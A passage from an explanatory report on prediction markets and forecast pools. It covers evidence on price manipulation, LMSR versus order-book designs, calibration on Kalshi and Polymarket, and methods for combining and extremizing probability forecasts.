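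Manipulators may even make prices more accurate. *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a manipulator who wants the price near a target that the other traders don't know. The more uncertain they are about the target, the more an informed trader can earn by betting against the manipulator. More people then find it worthwhile to become informed, which can improve accuracy on average.

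The same incentive exists in an LMSR market. Suppose it would cost Bob 10 to commission the laboratory tests that support a probability of 0.60. If the price is 0.50, he can expect to earn only 2.01 from trading on the result, so he doesn't commission them. If a manipulator has already pushed the price to 0.90, he can expect to earn 31.12. The manipulator has in effect added to the agency's subsidy. However, Huang and Shoham point out that Hanson and Oprea's proof doesn't apply to market scoring rules, and that it assumes the other traders know the manipulator's average target and how much the target varies. Bob also has no reason to commission the tests if he doesn't suspect that the price is wrong.

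### Experiments in which manipulation worked

Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, gave the manipulator more money and a stronger motive. Eight traders, each with 300 units of cash and a private clue that was right two-thirds of the time, traded an asset worth 0 or 100. In 16 of the 20 rounds, a manipulator with 1,200 units, a third of all the cash, joined them. He knew the true value, and the experimenters paid him only for misleading forecasters who were watching the market.

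Without manipulators, the correlation between the average price and the price that the combined clues justified was 0.69, or 0.59 when traders had more cash. In the session with manipulators, it was 0.02, so prices were almost uninformative. This is evidence that manipulation can work, though each version of the experiment had only one session. The unfilled offers to buy and sell remained informative, but an LMSR market has no such offers for a sponsor to use.

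Deck and colleagues also explain why the earlier manipulators may have done so little. Each manipulator paid for their own losing trades but shared the benefit of a distorted price with the others, and so had a reason to let them do the manipulating.

The largest field test is by Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* They used Manifold, a site where people bet with a currency that they could donate to charity but not withdraw. Between December 2023 and April 2024 they picked 817 yes-or-no markets, each with at least 10 traders, and assigned each at random to one of three groups. They pushed the price up by 5 points, pushed it down by 5 points, or left it alone. The two groups they pushed started 10 points apart:

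| Time after the bets | Gap between the groups | Share of the gap that had closed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

Because the experiment assigned markets at random, the remaining gap must come from the bets and not from news. Other traders corrected prices faster when they could check an outside forecast. Markets whose question also appeared on the forecasting site Metaculus closed 47% of the gap in a week, compared with 23% for the rest, although this difference was only weakly significant. Markets with more traders also recovered faster, closing 33% of the gap, compared with 17% for those with fewer traders.

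In a follow-up with 110 markets that used a currency convertible into dollars, traders again undid only part of the shift. Manifold's automated market maker uses a different formula from the LMSR, but it also makes large moves disproportionately expensive.

These findings are compatible with the earlier ones. Rasooly and Rozzi's 5-point shifts were small enough to look plausible, and traders could earn little by correcting them. The study included only markets where such a shift cost at most $2. At a price of 0.60 in an LMSR market with b = 100, correcting a 5-point error earns 0.54 on average. The traders in the 2006 laboratory study had much more reason to act, because they knew that manipulators were present and which way they would push. The traders in Deck and colleagues' experiment knew that there might be a manipulator, but not in which rounds or in which direction he would push. He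 also had four times as much cash as any of them.

Rasooly and Rozzi also simulated a market with 11 cautious traders and found that only about 40% of a shift disappeared, even with plenty of time. When traders fully adopted the market price as their own belief, none of the shift disappeared. A sponsor should therefore give traders information that doesn't come from the market. Galanis's results in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* are consistent with this. Opening the market at 0.30 or 0.70 instead of 0.50 made no detectable difference on average, but it did matter in the puzzle the agents found hardest.

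Even a failed attempt at manipulation can make a forecast less useful. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, found that people making decisions from market prices relied on them too little when manipulators were present. Suspicion of manipulation also led them to worse decisions when nobody was manipulating the price.

### The protection a forecast pool offers

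A forecast pool limits the damage any one report can do by limiting its weight. Suppose five epidemiologists believe 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70, and the one who believes 0.50 reports 0.99. For comparison, suppose he trades last in an LMSR market with b = 100 and a current price of 0.60.

| Method | All honest | One false report |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.600 | 0.698 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.602 | 0.791 |
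| Median | 0.600 | 0.650 |
| Trimmed mean, without the highest and lowest reports | 0.600 | 0.650 |
| LMSR price, his budget is 50 | 0.600 | 0.757 |
| LMSR price, no limit on his budget | 0.600 | 0.990 |

No single report can shift the mean of five forecasts by more than 0.20. The logarithmic pool has no such limit, so a sponsor should keep reports between, say, 0.01 and 0.99 before pooling them. A false report's effect on the median depends only on which side of the middle it falls, however extreme it is.

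These protections weaken when several people collude to submit false reports. If the epidemiologist who believes 0.55 also reports 0.99, the median rises to 0.70. The trimmed mean rises to 0.78 because trimming removes only one of the two false reports. If three of the five people report 0.99, the median is 0.99. False names do the same damage here as in a market, since anyone who could submit six false reports alongside five honest ones would control the median.

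A sponsor can also weight forecasters by their past accuracy. If the false reporter is a newcomer with a weight of 0.05 and the other four share the rest equally, the weighted mean is 0.643 instead of 0.698. With such weights, forecasters have to earn influence, much as they do through budgets in a market. Both methods are vulnerable to a patient manipulator who earns a good record first.

The median and the trimmed mean also throw away good information. Suppose the forecaster who reports 0.99 is honest and has just seen a laboratory confirm the outbreak. The median is still 0.650. In the market, she can move the price from 0.60 to 0.99 and expects to earn 45.89, while a liar would expect to lose 117.51 on the same trade. A sponsor who uses a median should therefore ask anyone whose report is far from the rest to explain it, and let the others revise their forecasts after hearing the explanation.

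## Choosing between an automated market maker and an order book

A sponsor running a market must choose whether a subsidised algorithm or other traders will take the other side of each trade. The one large randomised comparison favours the LMSR. The biggest commercial exchanges run order books, but for reasons that matter less to a sponsor who mainly wants a forecast.

### A randomised comparison

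The Good Judgment Project ran both designs in the third season of its forecasting tournament. Atanasov and colleagues report that the project randomly assigned 664 forecasters to an order book and 679 to an LMSR market, and later expanded each group to 750. Each forecaster started with 10,000 in play money, and both groups traded on the same 147 questions. The project used the last price before midnight as each market's forecast for the day.

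The mean Brier score was 0.245 for the order book and 0.211 for the LMSR market (p = 0.024). The difference is statistically significant but modest, equivalent to always giving the right answer to a yes-or-no question a probability of 0.675 instead of 0.65. Participation doesn't explain the gap, since the median question had 80 traders in the order book and 74 in the LMSR market, with about 300 orders in each.

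How the project read prices may explain part of it. On a quiet question, the last trade in an order book could be days old, even if traders have since posted better offers, whereas the last LMSR price is always the current quote.

Atanasov and colleagues then looked at which questions produced the gap, though the experiment was not designed to answer this and they call these analyses exploratory. The two markets scored about the same on questions with many traders. The order book did worst, relative to the LMSR, on questions with fewer than 100 traders. However, the correlation between the number of traders and the gap was weak (0.17), and traders chose their own questions, so questions with few traders may have differed in other ways.

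The LMSR's advantage shrank from about 0.043 at the start of a question to 0.009 at the end when time was measured as the share of the question's life that had passed. It stayed roughly constant when time was measured in days before the answer was known. Both patterns fit Hanson's argument that an automated market maker helps most when few people are trading, but neither is as well supported as the overall difference.

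Because traders used play money, the market maker's losses cost the project nothing. A sponsor who pays in dollars has to weigh the gain in accuracy against the subsidy.

### Why the large exchanges use order books

Kalshi and Polymarket both run order books. Feil and Nendel (2026), in *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets*, put trading on the winner of the 2024 US presidential election at more than $500 million on Kalshi and about $3.7 billion on Polymarket. Polymarket began with an automated market maker. According to Gu and colleagues, Polymarket said it switched to narrow the gap between buying and selling prices, let traders post offers at a chosen price, and avoid subsidizing each new market.

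For a $100,000 purchase to move an LMSR price only from 0.50 to 0.51, b would have to be about 4.9 million, and the sponsor could lose up to $3.4 million on that question.

In an order book, makers post standing offers and takers accept them. These makers can protect themselves in ways that an LMSR maker cannot. Suppose news raises the chance of an outbreak from 0.50 to 0.80. An LMSR maker with b = 100 keeps selling as the price rises from 0.50, and expects to lose 19.27 to whoever hears the news first. A maker in an order book who has offered 20 shares at 0.52 expects to lose 5.60 if an informed trader reaches her offer in time, and nothing if she cancels it first. Feil and Nendel point out that order-book prices can therefore change without a trade, unlike LMSR prices.

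This freedom is less useful to the sponsor, because offers can disappear when the forecast matters most. Zang and colleagues cite evidence that Polymarket makers sharply reduce their offers near the end of a five-minute market that is still too close to call.

Makers also need profits to cover their losses to informed traders. In *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, Bartlett and O'Hara (2026) studied 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that traders bet too much on "yes" in markets that mostly end in "no". Makers take the other side, and their gains offset their losses to informed traders. In markets about a single company or person, informed trades moved prices more than in broader markets, yet makers earned twice as much per contract.

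### If both were open at once

Zang and colleagues model an LMSR market and an order book on the same event. Suppose the price is 0.50, and everyone knows that news will soon move the probability to 0.60 or 0.40. Makers must post their offers before the news and cannot change them. Informed traders then act on the news, followed by people who misjudge the new probability.

A maker who offers to sell at 0.55 loses money if the news is good, because informed traders buy shares worth 0.60 from her. So she sells only at 0.60 or above and, for the same reason, buys only at 0.40 or below. Informed traders can't profit from those offers, so they go to the LMSR, which still quotes 0.50, and push its price to 0.60. With b = 100 and no fee, the LMSR maker's expected loss is 2.01, and the sponsor gets an accurate price.

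An order book depends on later traders for its makers' profits. Suppose the makers sell shares at 0.63 and buy them at 0.37, and the news is good, so a share is worth 0.60 in expectation. A maker then expects to earn 0.03 per share from an enthusiast who buys at 0.63 and 0.23 from a pessimist who sells at 0.37. She earns this by holding her position until the event is settled.

Trading records fit this account of makers' profits. Zang and colleagues examined 738,393 trades in 275 of Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin price markets, covering about a day. Among accounts that persistently acted as makers, 91.4% of the profit came at settlement and less than 9% came from buying and selling beforehand. They report that makers across Polymarket also earn mostly at settlement, based on a separate study of 588 million trades.

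The evidence on where informed traders would go is much weaker. Neither data set includes an automated market maker, so no trader had the choice in the model. Some of the findings come only from these very short Bitcoin contracts. Makers in the model also cannot revise their offers, although Zang and colleagues acknowledge that being able to do so is a large part of why exchanges use order books. Two of the three authors are affiliated with the company Gensyn AI.

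### Separate books for related outcomes

An event with several possible outcomes usually has one order book per outcome, and nothing forces their prices to sum to 1. Suppose one of three flu strains will be dominant next winter. In each strain's book, the best offer to sell is 0.47 and the best offer to buy is 0.28, so the midpoint is 0.375 and the three midpoints sum to 1.125. If every offer drops by 0.04, the midpoints sum to 1.005, but buying one strain and selling another still costs 0.19 (0.47 − 0.28 before the drop, 0.43 − 0.24 after).

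Zang and colleagues use this argument to show that trades between outcomes determine only the differences between prices, not their overall level. Competition among market makers doesn't determine the level either. In an LMSR market with one outcome per strain, the prices always sum to 1, and nobody can move them without taking a position that could lose money.

The problem is milder in their data than the theory allows. They rebuilt the books of 16,036 Polymarket events with two to ten outcomes and calculated the cost of buying "yes" on every outcome, a bundle that always pays $1. The excess over $1 rose by 0.060 for each unit of ln(n), where n is the number of outcomes, so the bundle cost about 10 cents more with ten outcomes than with two. The gap between midpoints and ask prices accounted for 96% of the increase. About half of the increase also appeared in bundles of unrelated markets,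 which suggests that much of it is an ordinary trading cost.

The midpoints summed to 1 on average over a book's life. But when Zang and colleagues compared events at the same time before settlement, the sum was higher for events with more outcomes, especially 7 to 30 days ahead. A trader could profit by selling every outcome, but would have to tie up money for weeks. A sponsor can divide each midpoint by their total to make them sum to 1, but this won't show which outcome is overpriced.

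### The link to cryptocurrency exchanges

Many cryptocurrency exchanges use a constant-function market maker, which holds reserves of several assets and accepts a trade only if a chosen function of those reserves has the same value before and after (Angeris, Chitra and colleagues, 2023, *The Geometry of Constant Function Market Makers*). In Uniswap, that function is the product of the two reserves.

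The same rule can run a prediction market. Suppose a pool holds 100 "yes" and 100 "no" shares, so the product is 10,000. A trader who wants "yes" shares pays 50, which the pool turns into 50 shares of each kind because one "yes" and one "no" share together always pay 1. The pool now has 150 of each. It gives her 83.33 "yes" shares and keeps 66.67, which restores the product to 10,000. The price of "yes" is the "no" reserve divided by the total, and it rises from 0.50 to 0.692. An LMSR market with the same worst-case loss of 100 would have b = 144.27, and her 50 would buy 87.06 shares and raise the price to 0.646.

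The pool's first step, turning cash into shares of each kind, is also what makes cost-function markets equivalent to such pools, as Frongillo and colleagues proved. A cash payment of c is the same as handing over c shares of every outcome, so cash drops out. For a yes-or-no LMSR market, the rule becomes

exp(−"yes" reserve / b) + exp(−"no" reserve / b) = constant.

If the health agency deposits its worst-case loss of 69.31 as 69.31 shares of each kind, with b = 100, the two terms e^(−reserve/b) both start at 0.50 and sum to 1. Alice pays 91.63 for 138.63 "yes" shares, which leaves reserves of 22.31 "yes" and 160.94 "no" shares. The terms, and therefore the prices, are now 0.80 and 0.20. Neither reserve can reach zero, because its term would then be 1 and the other term would have to be 0, which would require an infinite reserve.

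Every well-behaved pool therefore has a matching proper scoring rule, and choosing between the LMSR and a pool means choosing a formula. Manifold uses a variant of the constant-product rule, which *Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets* (2025) describes as easier for ordinary users to understand than the LMSR.

*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that cryptocurrency exchanges moved from order books to automated market makers, while prediction markets moved the other way once they had enough traders. One likely reason is that a pool of two currencies usually holds something of value at the end, whereas a prediction-market pool is left mostly with losing shares. In the example, if the price rises to nearly 1 and the event happens, whoever funded the pool loses almost all of the 100.

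Cost, however, can favor an automated market maker. *SoK* (2025), a survey of blockchain prediction markets, concludes that matching orders on a blockchain is too expensive at scale. Polymarket avoids this expense by having an operator match orders off the blockchain and using the blockchain only to settle them.

### How accurate order-book prices are

An order book doesn't give a single price. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, describe a Kalshi market on whether US inflation in April 2025 would exceed 0.3%. Six days before the announcement, a "yes" share could be bought for 32 cents or sold for 28 cents, and the last trade had been at 28 cents. The forecast could be 0.28, 0.30 (the midpoint) or 0.32. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026) points out that such prices partly reflect the minimum price step and the number of shares on offer.

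Prices on the large exchanges are nevertheless informative. Bürgi and colleagues studied 313,972 Kalshi prices up to April 2025 and found that they were fairly accurate and became more so as markets approached closing. Cheap contracts were the main exception. People who bought at less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money, while those who bought above 50 cents made a small profit. This pattern, in which unlikely events happen less often than their prices imply, is called the favourite–longshot bias.

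The size of the bias depends on the topic and the time left. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket to test calibration, meaning whether events priced at 0.70 happen 70% of the time. Le estimated a slope that shows how far the log-odds of a price must be stretched to match what happened. A slope above 1 means that prices are too close to 0.50. Applying Le's Kalshi slopes to a price of 0.70, and ignoring any general tilt towards "yes" or "no", gives these probabilities:

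| Topic | 12 to 24 hours before closing | One week to one month | More than a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Sports | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Weather | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Political prices on Polymarket were also too close to 50%. But Le estimates that about half of the variation in slopes is noise, so a sponsor shouldn't apply these corrections mechanically.

Money locked up for months may explain part of the pattern at long horizons, since a buyer will pay less than 0.80 today for a share worth 0.80 next year. Feil and Nendel note that Polymarket was paying interest of 3.25% a year on some long-dated positions in July 2026, which should reduce this effect.

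Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, found in 23 million sports trades on Kalshi that calibration was nearly perfect in the middle of a contract's life but much worse close to expiry. This is compatible with the finding that prices become more accurate near closing, because prices can move closer to the outcomes on average and still be consistently too high or too low. Moshrefi also found that parlays across several games cost more than the product of the single-game prices, by an amount that grew with the number of games.

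None of these studies compares an order book with an LMSR market on the same questions. LMSR prices can also be too close to 0.5. Atanasov and colleagues found that the Season 3 LMSR prices scored best after being extremized enough to turn 0.70 into 0.75.

### Which design suits which sponsor

An LMSR market is the better choice for a sponsor with many specialised questions and few forecasters. Atanasov and colleagues advise against an order book when a question has about five or fewer ordinary forecasters. The case for an LMSR is strongest with play money, because the subsidy is free, and for events with three or more mutually exclusive outcomes, because a single market keeps their probabilities consistent. An LMSR also guarantees a quote on the day of a decision, though the quote will be out of date if nobody has traded on the latest news.

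An order book makes sense when the public already wants to bet real money on the question. Market makers will then compete to post offers, and a subsidy would mostly pay for liquidity the market would have anyway. If such a market already exists, a sponsor can often read its price for free. An order book also suits an operator who needs to break even, because nobody has to fund a guaranteed loss.

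A sponsor who is unsure about turnout can combine an automated market maker with an order book. Suppose the LMSR price is 0.60 with b = 100, and Bob has posted an offer to sell 50 shares at 0.65. Alice wants to move the price to 0.80. The system fills her order with 21.36 shares from the LMSR maker, which raises its price to 0.65, then Bob's 50 shares, then another 76.73 from the maker. Alice can buy 148.08 shares before the price reaches 0.80, instead of 98.08 without Bob's offer. The maker sells 98.08 shares either way, so the sponsor's worst-case loss doesn't change.

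Hybrids of this kind have existed since at least 2010, when Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm deployed one, but Zang and colleagues note that they have not scaled. For a single yes-or-no question, it is enough to always fill orders from the cheapest source. Matching is harder when a bet covers several outcomes at once, because each purchase changes several prices and can trigger other people's offers. In 2018, Hoda Heidari and colleagues published the first algorithm for combining a cost-function market maker with standing offers under continuous trading.

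## Building a forecast pool as the alternative

A market should be compared with a carefully built forecast pool. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, a study of a geopolitical forecasting tournament, found that an order-book market beat a simple average of individual forecasts but lost to team forecasts that the researchers had weighted and adjusted. Building a pool means asking each person for a probability, paying or ranking them by a proper score, and combining the answers.

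### Collecting the forecasts

The Good Judgment Project ran polls of this kind alongside its markets. Atanasov and colleagues report that forecasters could revise their probabilities as often as they liked until a question closed. Each forecast carried over to the next day unless the forecaster changed it, and her score for the question was the average of her daily Brier scores. For days before her first forecast and for questions she skipped, the project gave her the average score of the active forecasters in her group, so she had no reason to guess when she knew nothing.

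The project paid for participation, not accuracy. Anyone who made at least 25 forecasts in a season received a gift certificate, worth $250 in later seasons. The project also published a list of the 50 most accurate forecasters and invited the top 2% to join an elite group. Someone who cares only about reaching the top of a ranking may do better by forecasting more boldly than she believes, so a ranking is not quite a proper score. Paying each person by the logarithmic score avoids this problem, but the sponsor then pays many times for the same information.

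### Linear or logarithmic

The linear pool gives consistent answers when the sponsor merges outcomes. Suppose one of three flu strains, A, B or C, will dominate next winter. Alice gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and Bob gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4.

| | A | B | C | A, if the agency merges B and C first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.556 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.50 |

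Alice and Bob agree on the probability of strain A, but the logarithmic pool raises it to 0.556 because it lowers the probabilities of the outcomes they disagree about. Dietrich and List cite a theorem that, with three or more outcomes, only linear pools both leave a unanimous forecast unchanged and make each event's pooled probability depend solely on the probabilities people gave that event. A linear pool must keep each person's weight the same across events. If the agency gave Alice extra weight on strain A alone, the pooled probabilities could no longer sum to 1.

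The first section showed that the logarithmic pool gives the same answer whether people apply new evidence before or after pooling. This works because public evidence multiplies everyone's probability for an outcome by the same number L, before rescaling. In the weighted geometric mean, L is raised to the sum of the weights, which is 1, so the pooled probability is also multiplied by L before rescaling.

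This is the right response to public news but not to private news. If only Alice sees a test result that doubles her odds, an equal-weight logarithmic pool raises its odds by a factor of just 1.41. Dietrich and List prove that only multiplicative pools respond fully to private news. These pools multiply everyone's probabilities together with a fixed set of starting probabilities and then rescale, as in the calculation that turned 0.80 and 0.60 into 0.857. Dietrich and List recommend logarithmic pooling for people with the same information and multiplicative pooling for people with separate information.

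### Why an average of calibrated forecasts is too cautious

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that a weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts is never calibrated, unless one forecast has all the weight.

The outbreak example with hospital and laboratory reports shows why. Alice says 0.80 or 0.20, Bob says 0.60 or 0.40, and both are calibrated.

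| Alice | Bob | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | How often an outbreak follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.710 | 85.7% |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.620 | 72.7% |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.380 | 27.3% |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.290 | 14.3% |

Each pool is too close to 0.50 in every row. Alice's forecast of 0.80 already reflects her uncertainty about everything she doesn't know, including Bob's results, and averaging does not remove that uncertainty when Bob supplies his results.

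*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) shows that when forecasters are calibrated, the linear pool's underconfidence is twice their average disagreement. In the outbreak example, the pool's probabilities imply an average Brier score of 0.446, but it scores 0.354. The gap of 0.093 is twice the average disagreement of 0.046, where disagreement is the variance of the two forecasts summed over both outcomes.

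Forecasters are often overconfident, and averaging their forecasts helps when they are. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, cites work by Stephen Hora showing that a linear pool can be better calibrated than its overconfident members. A sponsor should therefore check how well calibrated its forecasters have been before correcting the average.

### Extremizing

The usual correction takes a pooled probability p and replaces it with

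p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a).

This raises the odds to the power a. With p = 0.70 and a = 1.5, the numerator is 0.586 and the denominator is 0.586 + 0.164 = 0.750, so the result is 0.781. When a = 1, the probability does not change, and a probability of 0.50 stays the same for any a.

The right value of a depends on how much information the forecasters share. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2016), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, give the example of a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Somebody draws one at random. Two forecasters each see one flip of it land heads, and each gives a probability of 2/3 that it is the two-headed coin. If they saw the same flip, the best combined forecast is still 2/3, so a should be 1. If they saw different flips, the best combined forecast is 4/5, so a should be 2. The sponsor can't tell the two cases apart from the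 forecasts alone.

Their general model treats information as a pool of small pieces for and against the event, which happens if the total is positive. Each forecaster sees the sum of some of the pieces. Suppose two forecasters each see 30% of the pool and both say 0.70. Their formula gives these combined forecasts:

| Share of each forecaster's information that the other also has | Best combined forecast |
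|---|---|
| 0% | 0.917 |
| 25% | 0.835 |
| 50% | 0.775 |
| 75% | 0.732 |
| 100% | 0.700 |

Satopää and colleagues conclude that a sponsor should extremize more when forecasters are numerous, expert and diverse, and less when they work together or share sources. They also prove that a small push away from 0.50 is more likely to improve the average than worsen it when forecasters hold different amounts of information. They average on a scale close to log-odds, and their model assumes calibrated forecasters and a starting probability of 0.50.

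That last assumption matters because extremizing can otherwise move the forecast the wrong way. If outbreaks occur in 10% of years, and Alice and Bob both say 0.30 on independent evidence, a person with both pieces of evidence would say 0.62, but extremizing with a = 1.5 gives 0.22.

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, therefore extremize the average by pushing it away from the prior instead of from 0.50. They measure a method by the share of the possible improvement over the prior that it guarantees, assuming each extra signal is worth less the more one already knows. For two experts, choosing one at random guarantees 50%, averaging guarantees 70.6%, and averaging followed by extremizing guarantees 76.0%. No method that ignores the prior can guarantee more than 70.6% in this case. For five experts, the three figures are 20%, 33.6% and 41.2%. As the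 number of experts grows, the extremizing factor that gives the best guarantee approaches 1.73, which would move an average of 0.30 to about 0.45 if the prior were 0.10.

### Recency and skill

Old forecasts miss recent news, and some people forecast better than others. The Good Judgment Project's algorithm kept only the most recent forecasts on a question, weighted them by who had made them, and then extremized the result. The weights depended mainly on past Brier scores, but also on how often people updated their forecasts, how much time they spent on the site, and their scores on tests of intelligence and political knowledge.

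For its fourth season, the project fitted the settings to the first three:

| Setting | Ordinary teams | Elite teams |
|---|---|---|
| Share of forecasts kept | 20% | 53% or 73%, depending on the pool |
| Top forecaster's weight, relative to the median forecaster's | about 16 times | about 13 times |
| Extremizing parameter a | 1.5 | 1.32 |

Suppose the agency holds five forecasts: 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60 from this week, and 0.40 and 0.30 from last month. Their simple average is 0.56. Dropping the two old ones raises it to 0.70. Giving the person who said 0.80 three times the weight of each of the other two raises it to 0.74, and extremizing with a = 1.5 raises it to 0.828. Dropping the old forecasts changed the result most, and it would have made the forecast worse if last month's forecasters had known more.

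The best value of *a* varies between data sets. A forum post, *Aggregating forecasts*, reports that an earlier study by Satopää and colleagues put it between 1.161 and 3.921 for the logarithmic pool. The lower value would turn a forecast of 0.70 into 0.728 and the higher would turn it into 0.965, so a sponsor should test a value from another tournament before using it.

### Matching the pool to the score

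The choice of pool can follow from the choice of score. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, pair every proper scoring rule with a pooling formula. For a yes-or-no question, let g(p) be the score a forecast of p earns if the event happens, minus the score it earns if it does not. The matching pool is the probability p* that satisfies

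g(p*) = sum of w_i g(p_i),

where the weights w_i sum to 1. Under the logarithmic score, g(p) = ln(p) − ln(1 − p), which is the log-odds, so the matching pool is the logarithmic pool. Under the quadratic score, g is a straight line in p, and the matching pool is the linear pool.

Their worst-case guarantee is that, for any forecasts and weights, the matching pool scores at least as well as the weighted average of the forecasters' own scores, whichever outcome occurs. The pool's advantage over that average is the same for every outcome, and it is positive unless all forecasters with positive weight agree. Any other single forecast has a smaller advantage in at least one outcome. With three or more outcomes, the result needs a technical condition, which the logarithmic and quadratic scores both meet.

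For Alice and Bob with equal weights and b = 100, the advantages are:

| Forecast | Advantage if outbreak | Advantage if no outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic pool, 0.710 | 2.46 | 2.46 |
| Linear pool, 0.700 | 1.03 | 5.89 |

Even with this guarantee, the pool will be badly wrong if Alice and Bob both are, and it may not beat the better of their two forecasts.

The same arithmetic shows a weakness in paying forecasters separately. If Alice and Bob discuss their forecasts and both report 0.710, together they earn 4.93 more whatever the outcome, and the agency can no longer see that they disagreed. The agency should collect forecasts before people can coordinate them.

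Neyman and Roughgarden also show how to learn the weights. The matching pool's score is a concave function of the weights, so a standard algorithm can make small adjustments to them after each question. The pool's total shortfall against the best fixed weights in hindsight grows no faster than the square root of the number of questions, so quadrupling that number roughly halves the limit on the average shortfall. The theorem requires a bounded score, so it covers the logarithmic score only if the sponsor rules out forecasts near 0 and 1.

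### Pooling when the overlap is unknown

Suppose the agency has two forecasts, no track record for either forecaster and no idea what they know. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2017) looks for the formula for combining them that does least badly in the worst case, compared with an omniscient expert who sees all the private evidence and knows how it relates to the event. The formula's regret is its extra expected squared error (the halved version of the Brier score), which equals the average squared distance between its forecast and the expert's.

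If the evidence can be related in any way, no formula has a worst-case regret below 0.25, and always forecasting 0.50 achieves 0.25. The pair of coins from the section on private information is the hard case.

Better guarantees need assumptions, such as that one expert knows everything the other knows and more, though the agency can't tell which. The simple average can then have a regret of 0.0625, which happens when one expert knows nothing and says 0.50 while the other knows the answer, so the average is off by 0.25. Arieli and colleagues found a formula that cuts the worst case to 0.0225 and proved that no formula can do better. It gives confident forecasts more weight, weighting each forecast x by 1/(x(1 − x)), or by the square root of that when the forecasts are more than 0.4 apart.

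In the other case, the two experts have independent clues. The omniscient forecast then depends only on their forecasts and the prior, but the agency doesn't know the prior. Arieli and colleagues use the average of the two forecasts as a guess at the prior and combine the odds as if the guess were right. The worst-case regret is 0.0260, and a small adjustment reduces it to 0.0250. No formula can have a worst-case regret below 0.0225.

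Later work closed most of the gap. *Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) treats the problem as a game between the aggregator and an opponent who picks the worst information structure. The resulting formula has a regret of 0.0226. It differs from earlier formulas mainly by extremizing more when both forecasts are near 0 or 1, such as 0.9 and 0.9.

Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, study a more realistic version of the problem. The earlier work assumes the clues are independent given whether the event happens. Chen and colleagues let the clues depend on an underlying condition that only sets the chance of the event, as weather patterns do for rain. Their formula multiplies the sum of the two log-odds by 0.585, which amounts to extremizing the logarithmic pool with a = 1.17. Its worst-case regret is 0.0255, and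 no formula can get below 0.0234. Formulas designed for the earlier problem have a worst-case regret of about 0.030 or more here, and the simple average again has 0.0625. With a different multiplier, Chen and colleagues' formula also matches the 0.0226 that Guo and colleagues achieved on the earlier problem.

For Alice's 0.80 and Bob's 0.60, the methods give:

| Method | Combined forecast |
|---|---|
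| Linear pool | 0.700 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.710 |
| Arieli and colleagues, one expert knows more | 0.720 |
| Arieli and colleagues, independent clues | 0.720 |
| Chen and colleagues | 0.740 |
| Linear pool extremized with a = 1.5 | 0.781 |
| Multiplied odds, prior of 0.50 | 0.857 |

The worst-case formulas extremize only mildly because they have to allow for every prior, but the Good Judgment Project could extremize more because it had results it could use to fit the amount.

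Adding forecasters doesn't solve the problem. Arieli and colleagues proved that the best guarantee against the omniscient expert returns to 0.25 as the number of independent experts grows. A crowd in which a quarter of people say 0.25 and the rest say 0.75 can arise when the prior is 0.50 and the event is going to happen, but also when the prior is 0.70 and the event is not. A larger crowd makes this pattern clearer but doesn't show which case it is. Their formula for the limit is uninformative below about a thousand experts, so the result is a reason not to ignore the prior rather than a reason to keep panels small.

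The agency can often find the prior from historical outbreak rates or from past forecasts, because a calibrated forecaster's average forecast on similar questions equals the prior. Chen and colleagues point out that this makes combining independent clues trivial in the earlier version of the problem.

Some sponsors never learn the outcome, for example because it stays secret or takes decades. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) studies a decision-maker who sees a stream of forecasts but no outcomes or payoffs. The paper evaluates her choices by their worst-case expected payoff. Under an added assumption about how the forecasts arise, it gives an algorithm whose average shortfall against a robust benchmark shrinks towards zero.

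### What a pool needs that a market does not

A pool needs past data to fit its settings, and a sponsor's first pool has none. The Good Judgment Project used 346 resolved questions from three seasons. Chakraborty and Das showed that risk-averse traders in an LMSR market produce something like a pool without such data, although the weights then reflect money, caution and timing as well as skill. A new sponsor can start with equal weights and little or no extremizing, then fit the settings once perhaps a few dozen questions have resolved. Satopää and colleagues offer a partial substitute for past data. Their model uses the forecasts on a single question to estimate how much information forecasters have and how much of it they have in common, since better-informed people tend to be further from 0.50 and people with the same information tend to agree.

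A pool also needs people who are willing to answer and keep answering. The project's recruits took about two hours of tests and an hour of training before they started. Keeping only the newest 20% of forecasts works if enough people update, but with five epidemiologists it would leave only one forecast. In a market, somebody who hears important news has a reason to trade on it without being asked, while a pool reflects the news only when that person next revises their forecast. Unlike a market, however, a pool also collects forecasts from people who agree with the current one.

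## Comparing the accuracy of markets and forecast pools

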